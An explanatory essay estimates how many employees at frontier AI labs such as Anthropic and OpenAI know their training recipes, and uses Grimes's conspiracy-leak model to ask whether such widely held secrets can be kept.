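# How many employees know a frontier AI training recipe, and whether so widely held a secret can be kept

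## What a training recipe is, and what it means to know one

A training recipe is the full set of choices that go into training an AI model: its architecture, its mixture of training data, its optimisation settings, its reinforcement-learning methods and the order of the steps. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the "frontier" models, the most capable of their time. They publish a great deal about what these models can do but much less about how they made them. Many people inside each company have to work with the recipe, though, and some observers conclude that a secret shared so widely cannot last. Whether they are right depends partly on what it means to "know" a recipe or to "keep" one, since both words can be used in several senses.

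### How developers make a frontier model

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pretraining, the developer feeds it text cut into word fragments called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token better. The next stage, post-training, now relies mainly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

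Few developers near the frontier describe these stages in detail, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is an unusually full account of one recipe, for a reasoning model of about a trillion parameters. The team first chose the data mixture, meaning which texts to use and in what proportions. It had hundreds of possible sources, so it trained several thousand small models on different mixtures and compared their scores on text held back for testing. The final mixture was 54.6% computer code, 15.8% science and engineering, 14.9% general web text and 5.4% mathematics, with PDFs, books, journals and other multilingual text making up the rest. Pretraining used 30 trillion tokens of this mixture and ran on 8,192 chips. A shorter stage called mid-training added 3.55 trillion tokens, with a larger share of science, mathematics and code, and taught the model to handle longer documents. For reinforcement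 learning, the team trained three specialist models (one for science and mathematics, one for coding and software tools, one for helpfulness and safety) and then merged their abilities into a single model.

In an earlier generation, the team trained two sizeable models on about 20 trillion tokens each, one with extra science data and one with extra code. Small trial models had favoured the science-heavy mixture for scientific text, and it led at first in the large runs, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway. The team suspects the cause was two repetitive sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. A recipe rests on many such results, including results about what to avoid, and they may not be apparent from the finished model.

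The leading labs disclose much less than this. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, puts the amount of text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", names one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and lists the kinds of source but not their proportions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, nearly all about testing, and describes the training data in one paragraph, as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists the GPT-5.6 models' parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), developers' technical reports describe mid-training at a high level but rarely explain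 how they built, filtered and weighted its data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on what they disclose, found that training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics across the industry.

The order of the stages is public, and the secrets are details within each stage. In pretraining, they are the exact architecture, the data proportions and the filters. In post-training, they are the tasks, the graders and the settings that keep a long run stable. Even at this level of detail, much is public. Microsoft took its pattern of attention layers from Google's published Gemma 3 design, and its tokeniser, the tool that splits text into tokens, from OpenAI.

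### The recipe and the model weights

Training ends with a file of numbers, the model weights. A thief would want the weights and the recipe for different reasons. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, points out that an adversary who steals the weights has a working model at once, with no further research. An adversary who steals the recipe still needs chips, data and capable engineers to build a model, but can then apply what the recipe teaches to one model after another. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training. A rival that obtained this technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

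A model's weights and its training recipe also need different protection. A lab can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, and nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. The recipe is scattered over code, internal documents, chat messages and people's memories. Access to the weights, though, can reveal some of the techniques used to train the model.

### RAND's account of algorithmic insights

A recipe is too large a unit for some questions, because employees and rivals mostly deal in pieces of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such a piece an algorithmic insight. They define algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that make AI systems materially better, for instance more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy, and they sort them into three categories:

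- Pretraining and training-time insights include architectures, training algorithms, ways of cleaning or selecting data, and scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with computing power, model size and data.
- Post-training insights improve a base model after pretraining, usually at low cost. Reinforcement learning from human feedback belongs here.
- Inference and deployment insights make a trained model cheaper to run or better at its work, for instance by storing its parameters at lower precision.

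The definition leaves out weights, raw datasets, computing power and general knowledge that is already public. It only partly overlaps with a training recipe, because it covers inference methods, most of which are not part of a recipe, and omits many ordinary settings that nobody would call an insight but that someone copying the recipe would still have to get right.

Six properties determine how hard an insight is to protect and how much an adversary would want it. The first is size. Some insights fit in a sentence. Microsoft, for example, let its learning rate, which governs how large each adjustment to the parameters is, fall only to a tenth of its peak instead of the more usual hundredth, because the model then did better after reinforcement learning. A custom training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much to pass on in conversation. Access is the range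 of people who need the insight for their work. A small research team can sometimes hold an insight closely, but many techniques are useful only once they reach engineers and technical staff. The medium is where the insight is held, such as source code, a slide deck for executives or someone's memory. An insight is often in all of these at once, and each exposes it to a different kind of theft. Observability is the extent to which outsiders can infer the insight from the product. Anyone could see that reasoning models existed once companies sold them, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

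The value of a training insight depends partly on its transferability and shelf life. An insight that works across many kinds of model is worth more than one that suits a single design. Shelf life, the time a secret stays valuable, can end when better methods supersede the technique or a rival finds it independently. That takes weeks for some insights and years for others.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how much information it contains, so the most valuable insights are not necessarily the hardest to steal. They cite the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, as compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. This is a judgement informed by a workshop of 20 experts, not a measurement, but the Microsoft recipe is consistent with it. Several thousand training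 runs went into a data mixture whose main proportions fit in seven lines of a table. A rival with those seven lines would have a starting point, but would still lack the filters and the weights given to the hundreds of underlying datasets.

### Four grades of knowing

"How many people know the recipe?" has at least four answers, one for each sense of "know".

| Grade | What the person has | What she could pass on |
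|---|---|---|
| Headline idea | Awareness that a method exists or that it works | A direction for a rival's own research |
| Access | Permission and the technical means to open the recipe or parts of it, whether or not she has read them | Whatever the files contain, while the access lasts |
| Working knowledge | The ability to reproduce a technique from memory, without the lab's files | That technique, even years after leaving |
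| Command of the whole recipe | A grasp of all the main choices and of how they depend on each other | Enough to direct a similar training run, given staff and chips |

A person can have one of these grades of knowledge without having the lesser ones. For example, an engineer who can open the repository that holds the training code, but never has, may not know even the headline idea. If she resigns and the lab closes her account, she takes nothing with her. But while the account is live, a hacker who steals her password can read everything it gives access to, and she could read it all herself if someone bribed or threatened her. A count of people with access therefore measures the number of ways into the files and overstates what employees know.

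Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary lab in which a researcher who works on data asks a colleague how the efficiency of a new training recipe depends on the composition of the data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see. The researcher needed only part of it, but dozens of people now have access to all of it, and perhaps three or four will ever read it closely enough to repeat any of it.

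An executive who knows only that a method works is often the least dangerous case, because she can't tell a rival how to use it. But research is expensive largely because most ideas fail, so a rival that learns a particular approach has worked for a competitor can better decide where to spend its effort. The executive adds nothing if outsiders can already infer the method from the product. Her confirmation is more valuable when they had dismissed the idea, and may then be worth more to a rival than the code itself.

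The third case is a departing researcher who remembers three tricks out of ten. She has working knowledge of three techniques but no command of the recipe. Counting the tricks doesn't measure how much of the recipe she knows, because although some may work largely on their own, as the slower learning-rate decay might, others depend on earlier steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which the same reinforcement-learning method greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, Alibaba's model, but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. Qwen's mid-training, unlike Llama's, had been rich in reasoning. A researcher who remembered the reinforcement-learning method but not the mid-training behind it might give her new employer a technique that did nothing. She would also be missing much of the tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing the work and find hard to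 write down.

Probably few people understand a whole recipe, and doing so is getting harder. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers and host Nathan Lambert, who built post-training recipes together at the research institute Ai2, recall that in 2022 a single team could manage the post-training of a leading model. By 2026 several developers were training ten or more specialist models and distilling them into one, which lets a company divide the work among many teams. Lambert says that when companies ask him for advice, he would need to spend about twenty hours a week on the details of their recipe to give useful answers. If an expert with the documents in front of him needs that long, most employees who contribute one part surely do not understand the rest. At some labs the whole recipe may exist only in the files and in the combined knowledge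 of several groups.

### What it means to keep a recipe

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010), a work of legal theory about the American government's secrets, builds on a distinction between deep and shallow secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. A secret is deep when outsiders do not suspect that it exists, and shallow when they know that someone is withholding information and can make some estimate of what it is. Most secrets fall between these extremes, and Pozen places them by asking how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it.

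The second of these questions is easy to overlook when counting heads. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign leader. If only intelligence officers know about it, their small number helps protect the secret, and so do their similar training, aims and habits of discretion. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers, whose job is to enforce the law, are also told, the secret becomes much harder to keep, even though few more people know it. Likewise, a lab's secret would be safer with a hundred long-serving researchers than with a hundred people drawn from staff, contractors and suppliers.

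A frontier recipe, taken as a whole, is a shallow secret by Pozen's test, because outsiders know that it exists but not what it contains. Everyone knows that OpenAI has one, and the company publishes a list of the kinds of data that went into GPT-6 Astra. But Pozen warns that a secret's depth depends on how broadly one describes it, which he calls the problem of specification. In the Second World War, Americans could assume that their government was developing new weapons, but hardly any outsiders could have guessed that one of them was nuclear. Parts of a recipe differ in the same way. A lab's use of reinforcement learning is no secret, its choice of graders is a shallow one, and a trick whose existence no outsider suspects is a deep one. This matters because people can search only for what they know to be missing. A rival that knows a lab has found a better data mixture can run its own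 experiments or recruit the people who made it, but it won't look for a trick it doesn't suspect, at least until someone lets slip that the trick exists.

A claim that a recipe has been "kept" secret must also specify from whom, for how long, and how much of it. A recipe may be safe from journalists and customers while a competitor learns parts of it from new recruits, and a lab that can shut out competitors may still be open to a foreign intelligence service. Pozen's fourth question concerns whether outsiders learn of a plan while they can still affect it. For a company, the equivalent is whether a rival learns a technique while it is still useful, since a leak matters little once better methods have replaced the technique. Outsiders may learn only the headline idea, one technique, or enough of the recipe to repeat the result.

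In the sense that matters for competition and security, a lab has kept part of its recipe secret if a named adversary has not obtained enough of it from the lab's people or systems to reproduce it while it still gives the lab an advantage. This definition doesn't count independent rediscovery as a leak, because a rival can reach the same technique through its own research, and end the lab's advantage, even when the lab's employees have all kept quiet.

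## How many people at a frontier lab can see the recipe

Two writers have published figures for how many people know the labs' training secrets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave his in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays in which he argued that American labs were leaving their most valuable secrets open to Chinese espionage. Dean (2025) produced figures in *Security Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop through 2027, with fictional companies in place of the leading American and Chinese developers.

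| Source | Number | Who counts | Grade of knowing | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Thousands | People across all the labs | Access to the most important secrets | A former insider's assertion |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | Dozens | People at one lab, for one breakthrough | A need for the implementation details | Judgement ("probably") |
| Dean, April 2025 | About 1,000 | Leading US company, 2024 | Access, and probably working knowledge | Assumption |
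| Dean, April 2025 | About 2,000 | Leading US company, through 2026 | Access | Forecast from the 1,000 |
| Dean, April 2025 | About 200 | Leading Chinese company, 2024 | Access | Stated without a derivation |

Neither writer shows a count behind any of these numbers.

### Thousands with access, dozens who need it

Aschenbrenner had worked inside a lab, and he describes very lax security: hardly any background checks, few barriers between teams, research stored on online services that were easy to hack, and people who talked too freely at San Francisco parties. His account is useful evidence that access was broad, but weaker evidence for his estimate of "thousands". According to The Information, OpenAI had 770 employees in late 2023 and Anthropic had 300, for a total of just over a thousand, including lawyers and office staff. Both grew quickly in the following months, but to reach "thousands"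 Aschenbrenner must have also counted Google DeepMind, and probably a large share of all employees. His total is plausible for the industry but doesn't help much in estimating the number at any one lab.

His other figure, dozens, is an estimate of how many people at a lab need the implementation details of a given breakthrough. He says more people need the basic idea. He uses the figure to argue that labs can protect their secrets, since a lab could vet and monitor a group of that size. The number of people who had the details in 2024 was presumably much larger than the number who needed them.

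The figures of thousands and dozens are compatible because a recipe contains many breakthroughs. Suppose it has 20, and 40 people know the details of each. If the same 40 people know all 20, they each know the whole set and nobody else knows any of it. If no two groups overlap, 800 people know one breakthrough each. With *k* breakthroughs and *n* people who know each, between *n* and *k* × *n* people know at least one. Specialisation therefore raises the number of people who could give away something valuable and lowers the number who could give away everything.

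### Dean's privileged-access employees

In his forecast, Dean defines a privileged-access employee more exactly, as someone with authorised access to more than 10% of the top 20 kilobytes of sensitive information from the past 30 days, ranked by usefulness. Twenty kilobytes of plain text is about 3,300 English words, so an employee qualifies with access to roughly 330 words, less than a page. In one passage Dean applies the 10% to the top 10 kilobytes instead, which halves the threshold to about 165 words. Under either version, an employee could qualify by having access to a single well-written message about why the team changed its data mixture.

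Dean's definition concerns permission, so an employee counts whether or not she has opened the files. It covers only the past month. An engineer who can read three years of old experiments, but none of the newest, does not count, although she may have access to most of what a rival several months behind would want. An executive who receives a short weekly summary of the best results probably does count. Applying the definition also requires ranking the information by usefulness, which outsiders can't do and a lab's own researchers would probably argue about. The definition makes clear what Dean is estimating, but nobody has used it to count the staff of a real company.

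In the forecast, Dean uses 1,000 for four different quantities. He calls it an "assumption" when he uses it for the employees at leading American companies who can interact with model weights in their daily research. He also uses it for the employees with relatively broad access to algorithmic insights, who he says "can probably reproduce secrets from memory", so it covers both access to the recipe and working knowledge of it. He uses it again for the total number of employees at the leading American company. Polls of security professionals informed parts of the forecast, but the polls that Dean describes concern theft by states, foreign spies and the difficulty of reaching high levels of security, so they don't support the headcounts.

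He expected the American group to double by 2026 and the Chinese group to grow fivefold, to about 1,000. After that, he expected AI to take over much of the research and the companies to cut access sharply.

### OpenAI's shared code repository

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November, gives firmer evidence about access at one lab. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see the technical details underlying many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The company also used to keep much of its research documentation on the chat service Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub.

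OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. By the company's account, the shared repository, or monorepo, holds only part of its code and leaves out the model weights and other crucial information about how its models work. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another source said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure, so the tightening appears to be continuing.

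Both accounts can be true. OpenAI claims to have separated "much" of its most sensitive work, not all of it, and its critics were partly describing earlier years. A training run also depends on a lot of ordinary code that loads data, launches jobs and scores answers. A competent engineer could probably work out from that code how the stages fit together, even if the final settings were stored elsewhere. Reuters establishes that access at OpenAI extended beyond what people's jobs required, but it does not report how many people have access to the monorepo, which is the number needed for a comparison with Dean's.

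### How AI agents turn access into knowledge

The same report points out that the monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred some attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material. Employees as well as intruders can therefore learn more from whatever code they can access.

Suppose an engineer who maintains a lab's billing system has access to the shared code and wants to know how the latest model's data mixture was developed. A few years ago, she would have had to guess which of thousands of folders held the data pipeline, distinguish the final run's settings from those of abandoned experiments, and find the chat thread explaining a late change. Because she didn't know the field, that might have taken her days, and she would probably have needed a colleague's help. Now an AI agent running under her account can search the code for every mention of a data source,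 sort the configuration files by date, match them with messages from the same week, write her a two-page explanation and answer her questions. With the same permissions, she can get close to a working knowledge of the data mixture in an afternoon.

Until recently, most people with access to a secret never learned it, because reading was slow and dull. If someone pasted a recipe into a chat channel with dozens of members, probably only a few of them would study it. Now any of them could ask an AI agent for the main points, and so could a hacker who had stolen one of their passwords. Employees can also use such tools for other purposes. According to a court filing, the OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors charged in October 2026 with planting a recording device had used an internal AI tool to look up executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia.

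Agents already do much of the work at the labs. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Agents there take part in Slack conversations and schedule meetings. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers a year earlier and found that AI was helping them succeed at tasks outside their normal expertise.

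Agents can also leave employees knowing less. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical employees half the working week. If employees read only part of it, an agent can apply a clever technique for one of them without her learning how it works. Some respondents to the 2025 survey worried about losing their deeper technical competence. Agents may therefore increase the number of employees who could find out a secret while reducing the number who know it, which makes the lab's access rules more important. An agent can't retrieve what nobody wrote down, and it can't open files that its user can't unless the lab gives it wider permissions than hers.

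### Headcounts

The number of employees who know any of the recipe can't exceed the lab's total staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from some 940 at the end of 2024. The article draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October, as companies do before a public sale of shares.

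Outside estimates of the same workforce have been fairly inaccurate. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 1,341 for the last quarter of 2024, about 40% more than the filing. It gives 4,747 for the second quarter of 2026, whereas Palazzolo's company profile for The Information, last updated that May, gives around 3,000. Since published counts of the whole payroll can differ this much, an outside estimate of how many employees know the secrets is unlikely to be accurate to within a few hundred.

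The number of people who can see the recipe is harder to estimate at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI companies, warns that figures for OpenAI's staff appear only sporadically and that a newly reported number may be months old. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company, and engineers elsewhere in Google build the chips and software it uses to train its models, so its headcount alone would not show how many people can see its methods.

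Dean's figure of 1,000 employees with privileged access in 2024 would have been more than Anthropic's entire staff. His forecast is for whichever American company is in the lead, and OpenAI was larger, but even there the figure would have included many people with no part in research. His figure of 2,000 for 2026 looks more reasonable, at 38% of Anthropic's current workforce, mainly because Anthropic grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, far faster than he expected the leading lab to grow.

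Access to the recipe has probably not grown as fast as headcount, since many of the new employees work in sales. A separate Epoch AI analysis of the labs' job postings found that over a year the share of open roles in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Postings are an imperfect guide to current staff, because one posting may lead to ten hires or none, but they show a clear shift toward sales.

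Nathan Lambert's *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, published in Interconnects, draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs. He writes that the core language-modelling teams at the most effective labs stay small as the company grows. A lab can easily add people to gather data or build tests, but it seems impossible to enlarge the group that makes the final decisions on architecture and data. Modelling research as a whole accounts for less than half of the headcount at the leading companies.

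### Author lists as a proxy

Technical reports sometimes name the people who worked on a model, and these lists suggest how many people might know the recipe. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) credits roughly 280 people. Google's first Gemini report (2023) names more than 900, DeepSeek's V3 report (2024) about 200, and the Kimi K2 report (2025), from the Chinese lab Moonshot, more than 150.

The GPT-4 list was equivalent to about three-quarters of OpenAI's workforce, which The Information put at 375 in February 2023, a month before the report came out. The list credits people for legal work, finance and communications as well as for designing the training run. DeepSeek's list has separate headings for data annotation and for business and compliance. Somebody who negotiated a contract or labelled examples may have learned nothing about the model's optimisation settings, and even the engineers mostly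 contributed one part each.

Author lists also leave out employees who could open the training code but did not work on that model, and they usually leave out system administrators who can read every file. The list is fixed at publication, but employees who join later can study the recipe for as long as they have access to the files. Companies may also have reasons to omit names, since rival recruiters can use a list of contributors to decide whom to call.

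These errors don't cancel out, because the lists include many people who had little access and leave out others who had a lot. At best, the lists give the order of magnitude of the workforce behind a model. DeepSeek's total matches Dean's figure of 200 for the leading Chinese company in 2024, but this is weak evidence of how many people hold secrets, because DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and much of what those people know is no longer secret.

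A long author list can also reflect how much labour it took to discover a recipe rather than how many people must understand it. Lambert gives the example of Tülu 3, an openly published post-training recipe from his time at Ai2. It had more than 20 authors, but he thinks two to four focused engineers could apply the same approach. Tülu 3 is well documented, and a frontier lab's methods would be harder to pick up. But the example suggests that, with good instructions, far fewer people may be needed to repeat a technique than to create it.

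### From total staff to working knowledge

Anthropic is the best example to work through because its total headcount is reliable. Every later step in the estimate depends on assumptions, so each produces a range.

| Group at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Estimate | How to get there |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | 5,300 | Company filing |
| Research staff, including research engineers | 1,000–2,000 | 20–40% of all employees, rounded |
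| People with access to substantial parts of the recipe | 500–2,500 | Low: half of the smaller research group. High: all of the larger one, plus 500 others |
| People with working knowledge of at least one important current technique | 100–1,250 | 20–50% of those with access |
| People with command of the whole recipe | 5–50 | Judgement, from Lambert's account of who makes the final decisions |

Research staff must make up less than half of the company if Lambert is right about modelling research, and the growing sales force lowers their share further. A share of 20 per cent would be low for a company whose product is a model, but it is possible if most of its engineers work on products and infrastructure.

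Access to the recipe can be narrower or wider than the research department. A strict lab might withhold the main recipe from half of its researchers, such as those who study the effects of AI on society. A permissive lab would give access to all of its researchers, as well as infrastructure engineers, security staff, administrators and executives, which is why the top of the range exceeds the number of researchers. Following Lambert's advice would move a lab towards the top of the range. He recommends that training teams avoid information silos, because people need to build quickly on the successes of those around them.

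Working knowledge is just as hard to estimate. Some of those with access run the computers or test the finished model and could not reproduce any of the training methods unaided. Others have spent a year on one technique and could rebuild it at a new employer within weeks. An estimate that 20–50% of those with access have working knowledge allows for both a lab with many support staff and one made up mostly of specialists. AI agents make this figure less stable, because an employee without working knowledge could gain it by asking an agent for an explanation.

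A lab would fall at the ends of these ranges only if it combined all the lowest assumptions or all the highest. The geometric midpoint, which suits ranges produced by multiplication, is about 1,100 people with access and 350 with working knowledge of at least one technique. Dean's 2,000 is towards the top of the access range. His suggestion that everyone with broad access could probably reproduce secrets from memory looks too strong. The 350 also fits Aschenbrenner's figure of dozens of people per breakthrough, because 20 techniques with 40 experts each would give a total between 40 and 800, depending on how much the groups overlap.

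Estimating how many employees have access to the recipe adds as much uncertainty as estimating how many have working knowledge of it. Each step multiplies the ratio of the highest figure to the lowest by 2.5. But access is largely controlled by a lab's management, which decides who may open which files. Two labs with the same headcount and talent could therefore differ severalfold in how many people can see their recipes.

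### Former employees, contractors and partners

The number of people who have ever known a secret can only grow, even when the number who currently know it falls. When a researcher leaves and a replacement learns her work, two people know how to do the job, although the lab still has only one person doing it.

Anthropic's short average tenure is a result of rapid hiring and is not evidence of high turnover, or that a great many people have already passed through. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee has been there for roughly nine months. That is his own inference, but arithmetic supports it. The workforce grew from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months, doubling about every eight and a half months. At that rate, half of today's employees would have joined within the last eight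 and a half months even if nobody had ever left.

A fast-growing lab has few former employees for its size, and the proportion rises once growth slows. If staff grows steadily from *N*₀ to *N* at a continuous annual rate *g*, and a fraction *q* leaves each year, then (*q*/*g*) × (*N* − *N*₀) people leave over the period. For Anthropic, *g* is about 0.99. If 15% of employees left each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 660 would have left since the end of 2024, or one for every eight current employees. If the company then stopped growing and only replaced those who left, it would add almost 800 former employees a year, and they would outnumber current staff in about six years.

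Departures are also uneven across the labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than to move the other way (Fortune, 2025), so 15% may be too high for one lab and too low for another.

The relevant group for the recipe is the 350 or so people with working knowledge. If their number stayed level and 15% of them left each year, about 50 would leave annually, and after three years roughly 510 people would have known an important technique at some point. But much of what the earliest leavers knew would be out of date by then. If such knowledge stayed valuable for only one year, about 400 people would have it, including the latest 50 leavers, while if it stayed valuable for three years, all 510 would. The effect of turnover therefore depends heavily on how quickly the field moves. Turnover adds much more to the number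 with working knowledge than to the number with access, because people who leave keep what they know but lose their access when the lab closes their accounts.

Some people who don't work for a lab can see parts of its recipe. Labs buy reinforcement-learning tasks and graders from outside firms, whose staff know at least the tasks they wrote. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. The evaluators will check safety practices and may see little of the data mixture, but anyone who assesses how a model came to behave badly will need to know something about its training.

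Suppliers of computing power see less of the recipe. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing power, invest in it and compete with it. A supplier can probably tell how many chips a job uses and for how long, which would help it estimate the scale of a training run but reveal little about the methods. The supplier's engineers may learn much more if the lab asks them to help fix a failing run.

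## The argument that a secret known to hundreds must leak

If about 350 people at Anthropic have working knowledge of an important technique, and about 1,100 can open large parts of the recipe, it is natural to suppose that one of them will talk sooner or later. People have long reasoned this way about plots and cover-ups. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosopher's critique of the idea, follows it back to Machiavelli and finds it still in use as a standard reply to conspiracy theories. Applied to a training recipe, the argument has five premises:

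1. Many people know the secret.
2. Each of them has some chance of disclosing it in a given year.
3. Those chances are roughly independent, so what one person does has no bearing on what the others do.
4. One disclosure is enough to lose the secret.
5. The secret stays valuable long enough for a disclosure to matter.

The headcounts at the labs support the first premise. Whether one disclosure is enough is an engineering question, because it depends on what a rival can build from it. The rest of the argument depends on how often people disclose secrets, whether they do so independently, and how long the secret lasts.

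### From a leak rate to a probability

Suppose *N* people know a secret and each has the same chance *p* of disclosing it in a year. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − *p*. If the chances are independent, all *N* people keep quiet for that year with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*)

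When *p* is small, this is approximately 1 − e^(−*pNt*), where *pNt* is the expected number of leaks. The chance of a leak passes one half when the expected number is about 0.7, and 95% when it is 3. Only the product of people and years matters, so 2,000 people who know something for one year pose the same risk as 400 people who know it for five. Halving the leak rate reduces the risk as much as halving the number of people.

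Two labs can each have 2,000 people who know a training recipe for five years and still face very different risks of a leak. If each person has a four-in-a-million chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4%. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, it is 99.995%.

The rate depends on what counts as a disclosure. The philosopher Brian Keeley found it impossible to believe that nobody in a guilty government agency would confess, if not to the press then to a lover or relative. Hagen answers that a secret told to a lover may go no further, and that outsiders have no idea how many secrets people share this way. A researcher who tells her husband about a clever data filter has broken her employer's rules, but no rival has learned anything. For a lab, *p* should count only the disclosures that reach someone able to use them.

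The right value of *t* is the length of time the secret stays valuable. Hagen, following another philosopher, David Coady, points out that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, because the plotters may need secrecy only until they get what they want. Similarly, a lab needs to keep a technique secret only while it gives the lab an advantage. If 350 people know a technique that stays valuable for a year, the exposure is 350 person-years, far below the 10,000 in the example. A lab that replaces its techniques every year runs the risk again with each new one, but it would lose at most a year's advantage to a leak.

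### Grimes's model of conspiracies

The best-known attempt to put a number on *p* comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, published in the journal PLOS ONE. David Robert Grimes, a researcher at Oxford, wanted to test beliefs such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, which would require a very large number of people to keep quiet. He gives the chance that a conspiracy has failed by year *t* as:

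*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*])

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *N* conspirators leaks in a given year. Grimes treats it as a steady rate of failure. Because this rate can't exceed one a year, his formula never gives a 95% chance of failure in less than three years, however many people are involved. For a faked moon landing with 411,000 participants, his formula takes 3.68 years to reach 95%, while the simpler formula takes about 1.8. With 2,000 people, both formulas give a 4% chance of failure over five years.

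He estimated *p* from three real scandals. He assumed that the chance of failure had reached at least one half by the time each was exposed, then solved for *p*.

| Exposed case | People counted | Years to exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
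| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest of these rates for his predictions, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, a conspiracy of up to about 2,500 people could keep its chance of exposure below 5% for five years, and one of up to about 1,250 could do so for ten. At the FBI rate, a conspiracy of 2,000 people would have a 91% chance of exposure within five years.

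The original paper contained a mathematical error. When the number of conspirators changed over time, Grimes put the current number into his formula as though it had applied from the start. Some of his curves therefore showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling as conspirators died, which would mean that an exposed plot could become secret again. In a *Correction* (2016) published that March, he replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year:

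*L* = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*(*s*)] d*s*)

He noted that his main results did not change because they assumed a constant number of people. A critic replied in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* that the results held only because none of the tested conspiracies would have lasted long enough for deaths to matter.

The correction matters for AI labs because their headcounts change fast. Anthropic grew more than fivefold in 21 months. The original method, which multiplies the present workforce by the whole period, puts the company's past exposure at about 9,300 person-years. Adding up the workforce as it steadily grew gives about 4,400, less than half as much.

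### What Grimes's critics object to

Grimes could use only secrets that had come out. Hagen points out that nobody can list the conspiracies that remain hidden, so nobody can say what fraction of all conspiracies fail. A sample containing only failures tends to overstate the leak rate. Grimes accepts that his may do so, but argues that he compensated with generous estimates elsewhere, particularly in his headcounts.

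The other main objection is to those headcounts. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that the figure for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, "from director down to janitor", when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the programme. If 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a leak rate of 409 per million, a hundred times higher. Counting whole workforces therefore makes the rate too low, while choosing only exposed secrets makes it too high. Nobody knows how large either error is, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

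Even with a perfect headcount, the estimated leak rate would have a wide margin of error. If leaks happen at random, one observed waiting time is compatible, at 95% confidence, with rates that differ by a factor of nearly 150. Grimes had three waiting times, from three very different kinds of secret. One of them, the Tuskegee study, was hardly a secret, since its doctors published their results in medical journals. They concealed the truth about the treatment from the patients.

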